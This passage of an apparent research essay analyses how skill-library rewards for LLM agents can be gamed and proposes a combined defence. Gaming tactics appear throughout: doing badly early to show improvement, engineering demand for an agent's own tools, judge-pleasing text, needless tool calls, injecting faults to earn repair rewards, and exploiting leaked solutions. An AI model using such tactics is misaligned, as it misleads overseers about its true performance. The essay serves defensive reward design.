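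Dependence between skills can also hide harm. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) points out that later skills can inherit flaws from earlier ones, and that deleting the earlier skill doesn't fix the later ones. Removing a faulty skill may therefore change little, even if it caused much of the damage.

### Task streams

If a stream's score measures improvement from early tasks to late ones, an agent can raise its score by doing badly at the start. Scoring average success over the whole stream removes that incentive.

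Gaming is harder to prevent when tasks share a project, because an agent can create later demand for its own tools. It could convert one file to a new format and leave nine in the old one, so that later tasks need its conversion tool. Or it could patch the result of a recurring error without fixing the cause, so that its repair tool stays in use. There appears to be no documented case of either. Researchers can prevent both by starting every task from a fixed state and carrying over only the tool library, but the test then no longer measures how well the agent maintains a project over time.

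### Judged quality

Some rewards include a language model's rating of a skill, and text can earn a high rating without being useful. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studies a similar problem with GEPA, a method in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score higher. In one task, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and list possible objections to each link. The grader, another language model, read the objections along with the chain, so admitting a weakness could lower the score. GEPA found instructions that led the model to defend its links instead of criticising them. Across the paper's three tasks, scores generally rose while true quality fell.

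Much like a written skill, the instructions stayed in the prompt and changed how the model handled later tasks. But in the runs behind this result, the researchers had asked the rewriting model to look for exploits. The experiment therefore shows that such text can raise a judge's score, but it doesn't measure how often a model would write it without being asked.

Judges also have trouble with the decisions that matter most in training. A judge used to reward library changes has to evaluate single edits. Piao and colleagues' judge predicted the effects of single edits poorly, although it put pairs of finished skills in the same order as the test results 86% of the time. Better grading rules help only if the judge can apply them. The rules in *From Context to Skills* (2026) give low marks to skills that contain direct answers or tricks for one task, but the judge still has to recognise those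 answers and tricks.

CODESKILL's results are more reassuring. Its reward combines a judge's score with the measured effect of each skill. The judge's score levelled off after about 100 training steps, while the average measured effect rose from 0.004 in the first 20 steps to 0.158 in the last 20. The model was therefore learning more than how to raise the judge's score.

### Success conditions, caps and charges

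Giving a bonus only when the task succeeds requires no extra runs, and it would have stopped the chemistry agent from earning reward for calls that never led to an answer. But Kim and colleagues' bonus already had this condition, and tool use still rose to 100%. ARISE has the same condition, but the model gets the bonus even when it would have been correct without the skill. Training can therefore still reinforce skill use that doesn't improve reasoning, although Li and colleagues write that the condition prevents this.

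A cap like CIPO's still leaves some reward for useless calls. Kim and colleagues also tried a bonus that disappears once tool use reaches a target, combined with a penalty for too many calls, and reported the same trend. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a bonus of only 0.1 increased both the benefit and the harm from tool calls. A cap can also undervalue good tools, since a tool that helps ten times in a task may get no more reward than one that helps once.

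Penalising unnecessary work is more effective when the penalty covers the right things. When the chemistry reward also penalised extra calls, the agent stayed within 0.1 calls of the number needed. This required a list of the correct calls for every question, which is rarely available for ordinary work.

A library reward can instead penalise token use, including the tokens the agent reads. Rewarding only success can let token use grow. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) tested 16 skills that optimisers had revised. On average, agents read 16% more tokens with the revised skills than with the originals, and they didn't succeed more often.

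A badly designed penalty can discourage an agent from using tools at all. An early reward in *S1-VL* (2026) gave a full tool score to attempts without any tool calls, and the model stopped using tools. The researchers fixed this with a bonus for making at least one call, but the bonus also rewards useless calls. An agent can also avoid a penalty for making tools by writing them while it solves an ordinary task, which hides the effort among the tokens used for that task.

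### Hidden tasks and a frozen executor

If someone else chooses the test tasks and keeps them hidden, the agent can't store their answers or influence which ones are chosen. This requires a continuing supply of tasks that resemble later work. *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) tests each proposed skill in new paired runs and withholds some of the results from the model that writes the skills.

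Keeping task data out of the skills is a weaker safeguard. The system in *Learning by Doing* (2026) uses automatic controls to do this, and its skills raised pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 points. But the gain was largest on tasks that the agent supplying the examples had already solved, and the paper leaves open whether the skills transfer to new tasks in its main benchmarks.

Hidden tasks also become less reliable with repeated use. If a test has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 20 useless versions of a tool will appear to gain about 19 points by luck. A final check therefore needs tasks that no earlier version has been tested on.

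When the reward is the gain from using a tool, an agent in training can raise it by doing worse without the tool. Having a frozen executor, a model that training doesn't change, do the runs both with and without the tool prevents this. It takes additional runs, and the tools may come to suit that executor better than other models, as happened with the curators in *EASE*.

A frozen executor may still succeed for reasons unrelated to the skill. CODESKILL therefore multiplies the measured effect by a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how closely the executor followed the skill. This reduces the credit for lucky successes, but also the penalty for harm. If a skill distracts the executor and lowers the result by 0.5, the penalty is only 0.1 when the judge gives a score of 0.2.

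### Withholding, merging and audits

Randomly withholding tools prevents an agent from inflating a tool's measured value with needless calls, because hiding a useless tool doesn't change the results. However, the agent sometimes has to work without a good tool, and dependencies between tools still distort the estimates.

*Skill1* (2026) shows the problem with giving credit without such a comparison. Its agent retrieves several skills and uses one, but the system updates the scores of all of them with the result. A useless skill can therefore score well on easy tasks, as in ARISE. The agent's reward for writing a new skill depends on the run it has just finished, so the text of the new skill can't affect that reward.

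Merging duplicates defends against copied tools and saves space. In CODESKILL, merging and dropping skills cut the library from 1,252 skills to 676, while the average pass rate rose from 39.5% to 40.4%. But careless merging can remove a detail that one type of task needs. Merging duplicates also doesn't help when a parser is split into four parts, because the parts are not duplicates.

Audits can find problems that no score reveals. Biddulph and Carroll had a model delete the parts of the optimised instructions that described an exploit. The exploit became less common and true quality rose, although this relied on knowing in advance which exploit to remove. *Search2Skill* (2026) audits a skill by checking its main claims against its sources and marking each claim as supported, drawn from the model's own knowledge, or fabricated.

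Auditors don't have time to check every tool, so they have to choose. Starting with the most-used tools limits the damage any one tool can do, but an agent could spread useless code over many rarely used tools, as the npm spammers did. *SkillForge* (2026) instead prioritizes skills with the strongest signs of poor results, which finds harmful skills sooner but can miss useless ones that do no harm.

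### A reward that combines the defences

No published system appears to use all these defences together. One possible design is as follows:

1. Someone other than the agent collects recent tasks, sorts them by type, counts how often each type occurs and keeps the tasks hidden.
2. When the agent proposes a tool, a frozen executor attempts hidden tasks of each type with the old library and with the new one. Both runs start from the same state and have the same token limit.
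3. The agent receives the reward below. The tool enters the library only if it also passes a second test on fresh tasks.
4. From time to time, the system withholds stored tools at random and deletes those that no longer help.

reward = sum over task types of n × (P × change in success rate + tokens saved per task) − tokens spent on making the tool

Here n is the expected number of later tasks of that type, and P is the number of tokens that one more solved task is worth. The tokens saved per task are calculated from everything the executor reads or generates, so a tool's description reduces its savings. If the executor never calls the tool on a type of task, the system counts only the added tokens there, because chance differences in success would otherwise dominate the result.

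The formula contains no reuse count and no judge's opinion. Negative rewards have to count in full, or the agent could add a fault without penalty and then earn a reward for repairing it. Training should also not divide the rewards by their standard deviation, since that can give a trivial gain as much influence as a large one.

With P set at 10,000 tokens, the invoice parser (B) improves success by 50 points and saves a net 2,950 tokens on each of eight tasks. On the other 92 tasks, its description adds 50 tokens. Its expected reward is therefore

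8 × (10,000 × 0.5 + 2,950) − 92 × 50 − 20,000 = 39,000

| Proposed change | Reuse count | Expected reward, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A: date wrapper | 60 | −4,900 |
| Tool B: invoice parser | 8 | +39,000 |
| Tool C: single-task code | 0 | −15,000 |
| Tool B split into four functions | 32 | +24,000 |
| Copy of tool B, added after B | up to 8 | −5,000 |

The agent now does better by making no tool than by making A or C. Splitting B loses 15,000 tokens because it adds three more descriptions, and a copy of B has a negative reward even if copying takes no tokens.

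These are expected values, and a single test could be far off. With 16 hidden tasks involving dates and a success rate near 50%, chance typically moves A's estimate by about 106,000 tokens, so A would look worthwhile almost half the time. The system could require an estimate at least 1.3 standard errors above zero in both tests. A useless tool would then pass about 1% of the time, and B about 96%. Each test would take 32 runs per task type.

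The design can still fail in other ways. If invoices stop arriving, the forecast of eight tasks and the reward for B are both too high. An agent that can influence the record of recent tasks could make the types that suit its tools look more common than they are. After many proposals, the agent could also learn enough about the hidden tasks from the test results to fit its tools to them, unless someone keeps replacing the tasks.

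The most serious weakness is the check that decides whether a task succeeded. A function that finds leaked solutions would raise the success rate on hidden tasks for any executor, and could receive a larger reward than the parser. Neither a frozen executor nor random withholding would detect the problem, because the agent does pass more tests with the function. Someone would have to read the code, ideally starting with the tools that received the largest rewards.
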